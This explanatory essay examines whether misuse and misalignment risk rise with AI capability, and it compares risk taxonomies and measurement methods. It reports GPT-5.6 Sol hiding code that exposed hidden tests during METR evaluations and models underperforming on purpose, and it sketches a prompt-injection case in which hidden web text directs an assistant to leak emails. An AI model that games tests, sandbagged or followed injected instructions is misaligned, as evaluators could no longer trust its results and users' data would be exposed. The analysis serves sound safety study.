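# How rising AI capability is linked to misuse risk and misalignment risk

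## Capability, risk and the claim that links them

Many researchers, AI developers and governments hold that AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable. They are usually concerned about misuse and misalignment. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. For example, a fraudster might have it write convincing letters, or a thief might have it search a hospital's software for flaws. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its developer did not intend. In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that more capable systems create larger-scale risks, and they show this link in a figure of rising curves, which they call illustrative.

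This statement combines several claims, some much easier to defend than others. It sounds like common sense because a stronger tool can do more damage. Separating the claims requires a few definitions.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something an AI system can do when it tries or when someone prompts it well, whether or not it usually does so. A propensity is how often the system behaves in a given way when it could do otherwise.

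An AI system can have a capability but seldom show it in ordinary work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks and finds the most productive allocation when age and gender play no part. If the system has an age bias, then in a real workplace, where ages differ, it keeps giving the demanding jobs to younger staff. Its allocations are both unfair and worse than the ones it could have made. The system would get top marks on a skills test that left out the workers' ages, but the manager would seldom see that skill in use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it.

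An affordance is something people give a system to act with, such as tools, internet access, permissions or time without supervision. The rota system has few affordances if it can only suggest a rota, and more if it can send out the shifts and change people's pay. A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harm. For the rota system, it might be a manager who signs off every rota. For a chatbot, it might be training to refuse certain requests, monitoring of conversations, or limits on who gets access.

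Regulators have adopted the same terms. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to look beyond capabilities for sources of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the tendency to hallucinate among the propensities the code covers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives access to tools as an example of an affordance.

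Capability and propensity also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from item response theory, a body of statistics that psychologists use to score tests. In its standard form the chance that a system succeeds at a task is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one that rises past a lower limit and one that falls past an upper limit, so that success peaks in a band between them. Their illustration is a choice between a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth the most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5). A reckless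 system goes for the 500 and a timid one takes the sure 10, and neither error comes from being bad at arithmetic.

A system's place on a capability scale does not reveal its propensities, so researchers have to measure those separately. In their experiments, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. This work is new. Romero, Li and colleagues released rubrics and test questions for 28 propensities only in October 2026, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*.

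The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarizes two years of testing on models released up to October 2025. Success on its tests of self-replication (an AI system copying itself onto other computers) rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, the institute found no evidence that models tried to self-replicate unprompted, so the capability grew without any detected propensity to use it.

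### Risk as a sum

Risk, in the sense that matters here, is expected harm. List the ways in which harm could happen, multiply the probability of each by its severity, and add up the results:

$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

A rare disaster can have the same expected loss as a common nuisance. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion dollars has an expected loss of a thousand dollars, the same as a certain loss of that amount.

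Each probability then breaks into four factors:

$$p_i = P(\text{ability}) \times P(\text{willingness}) \times P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail})$$

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the third is the chance that someone already able and willing has an opportunity.

To steal a hospital's patient records, a person or an AI model must be able and willing to break in, and must have an opportunity, such as a network connection and enough time. The safeguards must also fail: the model does not refuse, the monitoring misses the attack, and the hospital has not patched the flaw. Misuse and misalignment differ mainly in where the willingness comes from. In misuse, a human supplies the intent, and the relevant ability is that of the person and the model together. In misalignment, the willingness is a propensity of the model, which might steal the records because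 they would help it finish a quite different task.

In this formula, capability directly affects only ability and severity, the latter because a more skilled intruder can take more. It can also raise or lower the other factors indirectly. Customers hand more work and wider permissions to a system that does the work well, which raises opportunity. Developers may respond to a stronger model with stronger safeguards. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. It also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, so although the last factor had fallen for some models, it had not reached zero for any of them.

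### How people measure capability

The simplest measure of capability is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. A single benchmark becomes less able to distinguish between models as they approach full marks, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the index, beating the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate of the trend as 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the five-point jump equals about four months of progress, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

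A more intuitive measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays professionals to attempt well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 50% rate applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

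By May 2026 METR's time-horizon measure was nearing its upper limit, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of work, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

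OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's coding agents went from completing 23% to 46% of in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of those that would take four to eight. iXBT notes that part of the change may come from staff choosing different tasks to delegate. Even so, agents that finish just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks are a long way from a 16-hour horizon. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data of this kind that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI does in real research, and that the gap is widening. METR accepts at least part of this, describing its own tasks as much cleaner than real work, with clear success criteria that a computer can check.

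Capability growth may be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent from August to October 2026 inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the index behind it favours easily checked tasks and outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

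Capability tests can also measure propensity by accident. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. AISI found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when a tester prompts them to, so a test can also understate capability.

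### Three readings of the claim

"More capable means more dangerous" can mean at least three things, and the evidence bears differently on each.

On the ceiling reading, the worst possible harm grows with capability, because a more capable system could cause harm in new ways or make existing kinds of harm more severe. A demonstration that a system can do something very harmful, under conditions as favourable as the testers can arrange, is good evidence for this. It is not evidence of how often the harm would occur, and the ceiling reading can be true even while expected harm falls.

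On the all-else-equal reading, expected harm grows when a model becomes more capable while the people involved, their intentions, and the model's propensities, affordances and safeguards stay the same. The natural evidence is a controlled comparison between a weaker and a stronger model. This reading is plausible but not trivially true, because greater capability reduces some sources of expected harm while it increases others. It tends to reduce mistakes, which are harms a system causes without knowing that its output would be harmful. For example, a model that knows more medicine should recommend fewer wrong doses. The reading is also hard to test in practice, because the training that makes a model more capable usually changes its propensities too, so a comparison of two commercial models tests both changes at once.

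The boldest reading is the proportional one, which holds that expected harm grows in proportion to capability in the world as it is, where developers add safeguards and customers keep handing over more work. Testing it requires records of real harm, some count of how much people used the systems, and a scale on which "in proportion" has a meaning. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has such a scale. Each extra degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature, but in Lewis's view no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so a score may put two models in the right order without showing how far apart they are. Even equal steps would not be enough to measure proportion, since 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, and a rise from 169 to 174 on Epoch's index does not make a model 3% more capable. At most, researchers can test a looser version, in which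 each clear step up in capability brings a clear step up in expected harm.

People easily confuse one reading with another. A successful break-in by an AI system in a laboratory supports the ceiling reading but does not establish the proportional one. A drop in how often models misbehave does not by itself show that expected harm has fallen.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, an older model handles a million tasks a month and does something harmful in one of every 1,000, causing 100 dollars of damage each time. Its successor commits one-tenth as many harmful acts per task. But because it is more capable, people give it 100 times as many tasks, and each harmful act does ten times the damage, since the model has access to larger accounts and more important systems.

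| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, far lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Harmful acts per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Harmful acts a month | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Harm per act, in dollars | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm a month, in dollars | 100,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |

The newer model is ten times less likely to misbehave on any given task, but it does 100 times as many tasks and each incident does ten times as much harm, so total expected harm rises 100-fold (0.1 × 100 × 10). Expected harm per task is ten cents for both models, so a developer that tracked only that figure would miss the increase.

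The last column changes only the rate of harmful acts, which now falls 10,000-fold instead of tenfold. Expected harm drops to a tenth of what the older model caused. A safeguard that stopped 999 of every 1,000 harmful acts by the newer model would achieve the same result without changing the model's behaviour. The break-even point is a 1,000-fold fall in the rate, because use and severity together have multiplied the harm by 1,000. With a smaller fall, the newer model causes more expected harm than the older one.

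## How taxonomies divide the risks

Most taxonomies of AI risk start by separating misuse from misalignment. They disagree about how to classify risks that fit neither category, such as honest errors, harm that many organisations cause together, and harm by the developers themselves. These disagreements affect claims about how capability changes risk, because a single category can contain some dangers that grow as models improve and others that shrink.

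### Cause and severity

In a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Atlas, Grey and Segerie classify each risk by cause and by severity. They identify the cause by asking who or what is primarily responsible. A risk counts as misuse if people are primarily responsible and as misalignment if the AI system is. It is systemic if the harm emerges from the way AI fits into economies, politics and the media, and responsibility is spread over many actors. They classify causes this way because they want to know where an intervention would work.

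The taxonomy divides severity into three levels. Individual and local risks hurt particular people or places, such as through a discriminatory hiring tool or a regional blackout. Catastrophic risks affect roughly 10% of the world's population but leave room for recovery. Existential risks threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The 10% threshold is loose, because one of the taxonomy's examples of a catastrophe is a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial system, and only India and China have that large a share of the world's people.

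Capability enters the scheme as dangerous capabilities, which are specific abilities that could enable severe harm. The chapter covers deception, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in), power-seeking, autonomous replication and agency. Grey and Segerie argue that the trends that make models better at ordinary work may also produce these abilities. A system that writes better code might write code to copy itself, and one that understands people's preferences might learn to manipulate them. The argument is strong for replication, which is largely software work. It is weaker for power-seeking, which is at least partly a tendency rather than an ability, because skill at programming does not by itself make a system seek power.

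The chapter's figure plots rising risk along different paths of AI development. On some paths the world is exposed to possible catastrophe for a long period, and on others severe existential risk appears suddenly. Because the curves are only illustrative, the figure adds no evidence that risk rises with capability.

They also list amplifiers, which make every category of risk more likely and more severe: races between developers, accidents, corporate indifference, failures to coordinate, and unpredictability. Races increase risk mostly by weakening safeguards, because a company in a hurry tests less. Risks in one category can also lead to risks in another. For example, corrupting a model's training data is misuse, and it may make the model misaligned.

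The categories have also changed between editions. *Risk Decomposition*, an earlier version from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), put harm from several interacting AI systems under misalignment. The 2025 chapter includes such interactions in the risks that are hard to categorize clearly.

### Who has bad intent

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the scheme that Google DeepMind uses, which divides risks into four areas according to which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. Nobody has bad intent in the other two areas, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

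Taxonomies separate misuse from misalignment because the two risks need different defences. A developer can stop a hostile user by restricting access to the model and watching for suspicious requests. If the model itself is hostile, the developer has to treat it as untrusted, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does.

Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment depends on the word "knowingly". In one of their examples, an AI system running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it did not know that the line needed maintenance. This counts as a mistake, but it would be misalignment if the system had known that the line would fail and that its developer would object. They use "knowingly" very broadly, so many cases that would otherwise be mistakes count as misalignment. The term covers a bias the model has absorbed as a kind of instinct, and even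 a sincere belief, learned in training, that a harmful action is good.

The distinction between mistakes and misalignment matters because capability affects them differently. Shah and colleagues name better capabilities as one of four remedies for mistakes, along with keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect, and releasing it in stages. For misalignment, they expect supervision to get harder as models become more capable than their supervisors. They leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

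They also say that their four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They imagine a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. The developer would need defences against both misuse and misalignment.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea of structural risk came from dissatisfaction with an older scheme that classed AI harms as either accidents or misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. They illustrate this with the railways of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent but disputed account, interlocking railway timetables helped to start and widen the First World War because they forced European governments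 to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the perspectives by asking whether changing one person's behaviour would substantially reduce the chance of harm. It would for misuse and accidents, where that person might be a criminal or a careless engineer, but it would make little difference for a structural risk. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which defines structural risks with nearly the same test.

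Their best example also shows how hard the test is to apply. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough to avoid the crash by braking, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that jerky braking would make the car look worse than its rivals, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Leaving the brake on would have saved her, so on a narrow reading the death fails the test for a structural risk. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the pressure made this kind of choice more likely. Changing one person's behaviour would not have been enough if someone else under the same pressure would have made the same choice.

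Negligence is another problem for the older scheme. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" is the term that suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

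Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) divide AI risks into four categories, which Chin (2025) lists in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* as malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The second and third categories separate competition between developers, which no company can end alone, from failings within a particular company, which it can fix.

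### Broad headings and lists of attributes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include reliability problems, such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, the experts judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

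"Malfunctions" is a poor category for testing whether risk rises with capability, because it includes both inventing facts and evading control. A more capable model should invent fewer facts, but only a fairly capable model could evade control. The total number of malfunctions might therefore fall while the worst possible malfunction became much worse.

Chin has a useful way of separating these cases. Instead of fixed categories, Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions:

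- intent, or whether someone means to cause the harm
- competency, or whether the model succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do
- entity, or whether the harm comes from humans, AI or both
- polarity, or whether one agent or several are involved
- linearity, or whether causes run in a straight line or through feedback loops
- reach, or whether the harm spreads beyond those involved in the activity
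- order, or whether the harm is direct or a later consequence of another effect

Competency is the dimension most directly related to capability. All else equal, a more capable model should fail less often at wanted tasks and be able to succeed at more unwanted ones. Classifying risks by dimension still requires judgement. Chin codes attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as having "internalized" reach, which Chin defines as harm that falls mostly on those directly involved, even though most victims of a released pathogen would be bystanders.

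In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei divides misuse by purpose, separating destruction from seizing power. A terrorist and a would-be dictator might use the same model, but they have different resources, and different people could stop them. His other categories are autonomy risks, economic disruption and indirect effects.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project led from MIT, is the most systematic comparison of existing taxonomies. Its database, extended since the first release, contains 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies. The database classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment, with an "other" option for unclear descriptions.

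| Attribute | Share of the risks in the database |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 41%, human 39%, other 20% |
| Intent | Unintentional 35%, intentional 34%, other 31% |
| Timing | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

Combining the first two attributes gives categories close to DeepMind's areas. Intentional harm by a human is mostly misuse, intentional harm by an AI system is roughly misalignment, and unintentional harm by an AI system is roughly a mistake. The percentages measure how often each risk is described in the literature, not how likely it is.

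Slattery and colleagues also sort the database by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and other researchers have since asked experts to rank the risks using these categories. One subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", accounts for 4% of the risks, although a quarter of the documents mention it. Slattery and colleagues describe such capabilities as leading to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or system failure. Because these capabilities are also part of several other risks, anyone who adds up risks across the database may count the same danger twice.

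### Capability as one source among several

The EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* states that systemic risks "should be understood to increase with model capabilities and model reach". The Act uses "systemic" differently from the Atlas, to mean large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. A biological attack by one terrorist with AI help could count as a systemic risk under the Act and as misuse in the Atlas.

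The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, divides possible sources of risk into three lists. The first covers 14 capabilities, including offensive hacking, long-range planning and evading human oversight. The second covers ten propensities, including misalignment with human intent, unreliability, lawlessness and power-seeking (which the Atlas classes as a capability). The third covers 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and how many malicious people might want to misuse the model.

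These lists cover sources of risk, and the code separately lists four risks that signatories must always assess. Three concern enabling attacks or manipulation: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control. A single source can contribute to several of these risks. For example, skill at finding software flaws could help a criminal attack a power station or help a model escape from the computer meant to contain it.

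The code also has a rule close to the all-else-equal reading of the capability claim. A developer can skip some of the work for a new model by treating it as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, if the new model passes all three tests. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to occur. Second, the new model's scores on suitable benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in propensities, affordances, safeguards or other characteristics that could be expected to raise the risk materially. A model with a clearly higher score that brings more risk therefore does not qualify, even if it behaves well.

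### What a formal model adds

Some authors put these ingredients into equations. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint from October, use the following variables:

- C for capability
- A for autonomy
- X for external access
- P for persistence, and S for strategic competence
- Mₐ for the degree of autonomous misalignment
- Mᵤ for the severity of harmful human misuse
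- W for the weakness of safeguards and governance before a catastrophe

They then write a separate risk score for each route to catastrophe. Two of these are

$$\rho_{\text{auto}} = f_{\text{auto}}(C, A, X, P, S, M_a, W)$$

$$\rho_{\text{misuse}} = f_{\text{misuse}}(C, X, M_u, W)$$

The first of four functions covers a misaligned system acting by itself, and the second covers human misuse. Two similar functions cover failings within organisations and competition between them. Capability, external access and weak safeguards appear in all four. Autonomy appears only in the first, because a person can do great harm with a model that takes few actions of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a variable left out of a function may still be relevant.

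The notation makes it harder to confuse one route with another. Evidence that models have become better at hacking is relevant to C but doesn't show whether they are more misaligned. The notation also makes proposed remedies easier to compare. Limiting a model's autonomy should help most against the first route, while limiting access to tools might help against all four.

The functions f have no specified form, so the equations do not determine how much capability matters or even require the score to rise when C does. Sienicki and Sienicki say that their scores are uncalibrated and are not probabilities. They also say that "more capable AI" leading to "greater danger" does not adequately describe the path to catastrophe.

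They also advise against multiplying the variables, since any zero would make the score zero. A chatbot with no tools has no direct access to the world, but it can still do harm if a person follows its advice. The earlier formula for probability does multiply its factors, but each is a conditional probability. Its "opportunity" factor would be zero only if there were no way to cause the harm, including through other people.

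Another of their equations expresses the common worry that capability is outrunning control:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

G is the gap at time t between what AI systems can do and the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop them. Calculating G requires measuring both on the same scale, and no such scale exists. If capability rises from 50 to 60 while control rises from 40 to 45, the gap grows from 10 to 15. But if another researcher measures control in units half the size, the same rise in control is from 80 to 90, and the gap stays at minus 30. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that without common units the gap is only "conceptual shorthand". They add that even a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have enough margin.

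### Three hard cases

How a scheme classifies borderline cases depends heavily on its wording. In one case, known as prompt injection, a user asks an AI assistant to summarize a web page, and hidden text on the page instructs the assistant to send the user's private emails to a stranger. In another, the head of an AI company uses the company's model to seize political power. In a third, a model cheats on a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it hid code in its submissions to METR. Applying each scheme's own definitions to these cases gives the following results.

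| Case | Grey and Segerie | Shah and colleagues | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions hijack a model | Misuse | Misuse, misalignment or mistake | Both misuse and accident | Human, intentional; privacy and security |
| A developer seizes power | Misuse, with overlap into systemic risk | None of the four, if the developer intends it | Misuse | Human, intentional; socioeconomic harm |
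| A model cheats on a test | Misalignment | Misalignment, if the model knows and harm follows | Accident | AI, intent debatable; AI pursuing its own goals |

**The hijacked model.** The Atlas treats attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI systems as misuse, which puts the focus on the attacker. The MIT repository places its subdomain for attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, not "malicious actors and misuse". DeepMind defines misuse in one place as the user instructing the system to cause harm, which doesn't fit this case because the user is the victim. Another of its definitions, a human deliberately using the system to cause harm, fits the attacker well. If the assistant fails to recognize the trick, its part in the theft also looks like a mistake. If it knows that its developer would object and obeys the attacker anyway, its part meets the definition of misalignment.

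The choice of label affects which defence people choose. To defend against intentional harm, Chin recommends that companies verify their customers' identities, and Shah and colleagues suggest limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Neither would stop this attacker, who only needs a web page and may never have had an account with the AI company. The developer can train the model to treat text on a web page as information, not orders. The company that connects the assistant to people's email can require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. The police can pursue the attacker, but that may do little to protect the next user.

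DeepMind's taxonomy has no category for a developer who uses its own model to seize power. DeepMind defines misuse as going against the developer's intent, and here the developer intends the harm. The case is not misalignment, because the model is doing what its developer wants. Nobody has made a mistake, and if one person is behind the plot, the risk is not structural either, because changing that person's behaviour would prevent it. Shah and colleagues never claimed to cover everything, but any definition of misuse that requires acting against the developer's wishes excludes this case. If a rogue employee secretly did the same thing, it would count as misuse, because the company would object.

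The Atlas has the opposite problem, because the case fits more than one of its categories. It counts corporations among the possible culprits in misuse, but it discusses the concentration of power under systemic risks. Its abstract also defines misalignment as conflict with human values "irrespective of developer intentions", so a model that faithfully helped with a coup would count as misaligned. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the case would presumably count as malicious use, although none of the four topics under that heading is about seizing power. Of these schemes, only the one in Amodei's essay has a category made for the case.

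Most AI safety measures rely on the developer to carry them out, and in this case the developer is the threat. Making the model follow its developer's intentions more closely would not help and might make the plot easier. That leaves regulators, outside evaluators, company boards and employees to act. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* partly reflects this, although the developer still writes the first assessment of its own risks. The Code tells developers to consider risks from the concentration of power, includes senior management in its definition of insider threats, and has provisions against retaliation towards staff who report systemic risks to the authorities.

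The Atlas calls the model's cheating specification gaming, a form of misalignment in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. In the older scheme it is an accident, because the system behaves in an unintended way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses models that find loopholes in evaluations under loss of control, because dangerous capabilities could then go undetected before release. DeepMind's definition requires the model to know that its developer did not intend the behaviour, and hiding the code is some evidence of that. It also requires harm, and a false score may hurt nobody until someone relies on it. The MIT scheme defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the cheating is intentional only if the goal in question is the model's rather than the developer's.

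If the cheating is an accident, the people who wrote the test can close the loophole and run it again. If it reflects a broader tendency to cheat, closing one loophole won't fix the problem, so the developer has to change how it trains the model, and evaluators should check the model's other results for cheating before trusting them. Choosing between these responses requires evidence of how the model behaves on other tests and in ordinary work, which the label doesn't provide.

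## Why misuse risk is argued to rise with capability

Large-scale harm requires both a motive and the ability to act on it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei takes this idea from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote about it 25 years earlier. Most people who would like to cause a disaster have lacked the skill, which has protected everyone else. Grey and Segerie call such obstacles bottlenecks and argue that AI removes them, so that one motivated person could do what once took teams of experts and a lot of money.

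The full argument has four steps:

1. The skills that make a model useful for honest work also make it useful for harm.
2. A shortage of expertise stops most people who have harmful intentions. A capable model ends the shortage, so more of them can succeed.
3. A capable model also helps people who are already experts, so worse attacks become possible.
4. One person can run many copies of a model, so the number of attacks depends less on how many people are willing to take part.

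In the earlier risk formula, wider access raises the ability factor, worse attacks raise severity, and running many operations at once adds more terms to the sum.

### The same skills serve both purposes

Someone who protects a company's network and someone who wants to break into it both start by looking for flaws. Laboratory work has a similar overlap. AISI found that models could write detailed protocols, or step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and adapt them to the reader's level of knowledge. A model does this in seconds, while a human expert takes several hours. These protocols help students, but they could also help someone with a dangerous project. The institute concluded that some of the barriers that had limited risky research to trained specialists were eroding.

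Some improvements, such as getting better at reading medieval handwriting, give an attacker little help. But when a skill has both legitimate and harmful uses, a developer can't easily remove only the harmful ones. The developer has to work out who is asking and why, which is hard to do from a few lines of text.

### More people able to do harm

Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. A person who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. People with both the skill and the malice exist but are rare. His examples include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of the attackers he lists used a contagious agent, and he thinks this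 was because even they could not make or obtain one.

AI would break the correlation by giving a specialist's skill to people who lack the discipline to acquire it. Amodei worries less about the facts a model can recite than about its ability to coach. He compares this to an expert helping a customer fix a computer over the phone, except that the coaching might last for weeks or months. Coaching can help a beginner who has made a mistake and can't tell what it was, which a written recipe can't do.

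Suppose that 10,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack and 1 in 1,000 of them knows enough to succeed. If AI help raises that share to 1 in 100, the number of capable attackers rises from 10 to 100, even though nobody's intentions have changed and no single attack has become worse.

This argument assumes that knowledge is the only obstacle. If the attack also takes hands-on skill, which AI can't supply, the result depends on who already has that skill.

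| | Capable attackers without AI | Capable attackers with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is the only obstacle | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 in 10 people has the hands-on skill, specialist or not | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| All ten specialists have it, and 1 in 10 newcomers | 10 | 19 | 9 |

The number of attackers that AI adds is

$$N(p_1 - p_0)\,q$$

where N is the number of people with intent, p₀ and p₁ are the shares who have the knowledge without AI and with it, and q is the share of newcomers who have the hands-on skill. Here that is 10,000 × 0.009 × 0.1, or 9. The extra obstacle has cut the gain from 90 people to nine.

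The proportional increase is less predictable. If specialists are as likely as anyone else to lack the hands-on skill, the number of capable attackers rises tenfold, from one to ten. If all specialists have the skill, the number less than doubles. The second case seems closer to real laboratory work, because years of training usually give a person both knowledge and practice. A study showing that AI makes people ten times more likely to know what to do would therefore not show that it creates ten times as many capable attackers.

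The other obstacles may also weaken. Amodei writes that advances in molecular biology have made materials much easier to get. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that sell custom-made genetic material filled an order containing the sequence of a historical pandemic virus. In AISI's tests, models also gave better advice than human experts on what to do when experiments go wrong, although advice can't fully replace practice.

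### Worse attacks, and more of them

Wider access and a higher ceiling can raise expected harm by the same amount. Suppose each of the ten original attackers could harm 100 people. If AI only widens access, there might be 100 attackers who could each still harm 100 people. If AI only raises the ceiling, there are still ten attackers, but each could harm 1,000 people. Expected harm rises tenfold in both cases if the share of capable people who attack stays the same. With both effects together, it rises a hundredfold.

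Refusing suspicious requests and checking customers' identities should stop many beginners, but a well-funded group is more likely to get past the checks or run its own model. Protection against such a group therefore depends more on securing its targets. AI's effects on beginners and experts also need separate evidence, because a trial in which beginners do better with AI doesn't show what experts could do with it.

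Amodei's main example of a higher ceiling is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that such organisms could be extremely dangerous because there might be nothing in nature that could break them down. They wrote that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei fears that AI could shorten this time, but he says that would take models far more capable than those of January 2026, so his case for a higher ceiling in biology is largely a forecast.

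There is more evidence in computer security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that two models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing. A jump like this could let more people carry out attacks, since a beginner can hand the whole job to the model, and could also let experts attempt harder ones.

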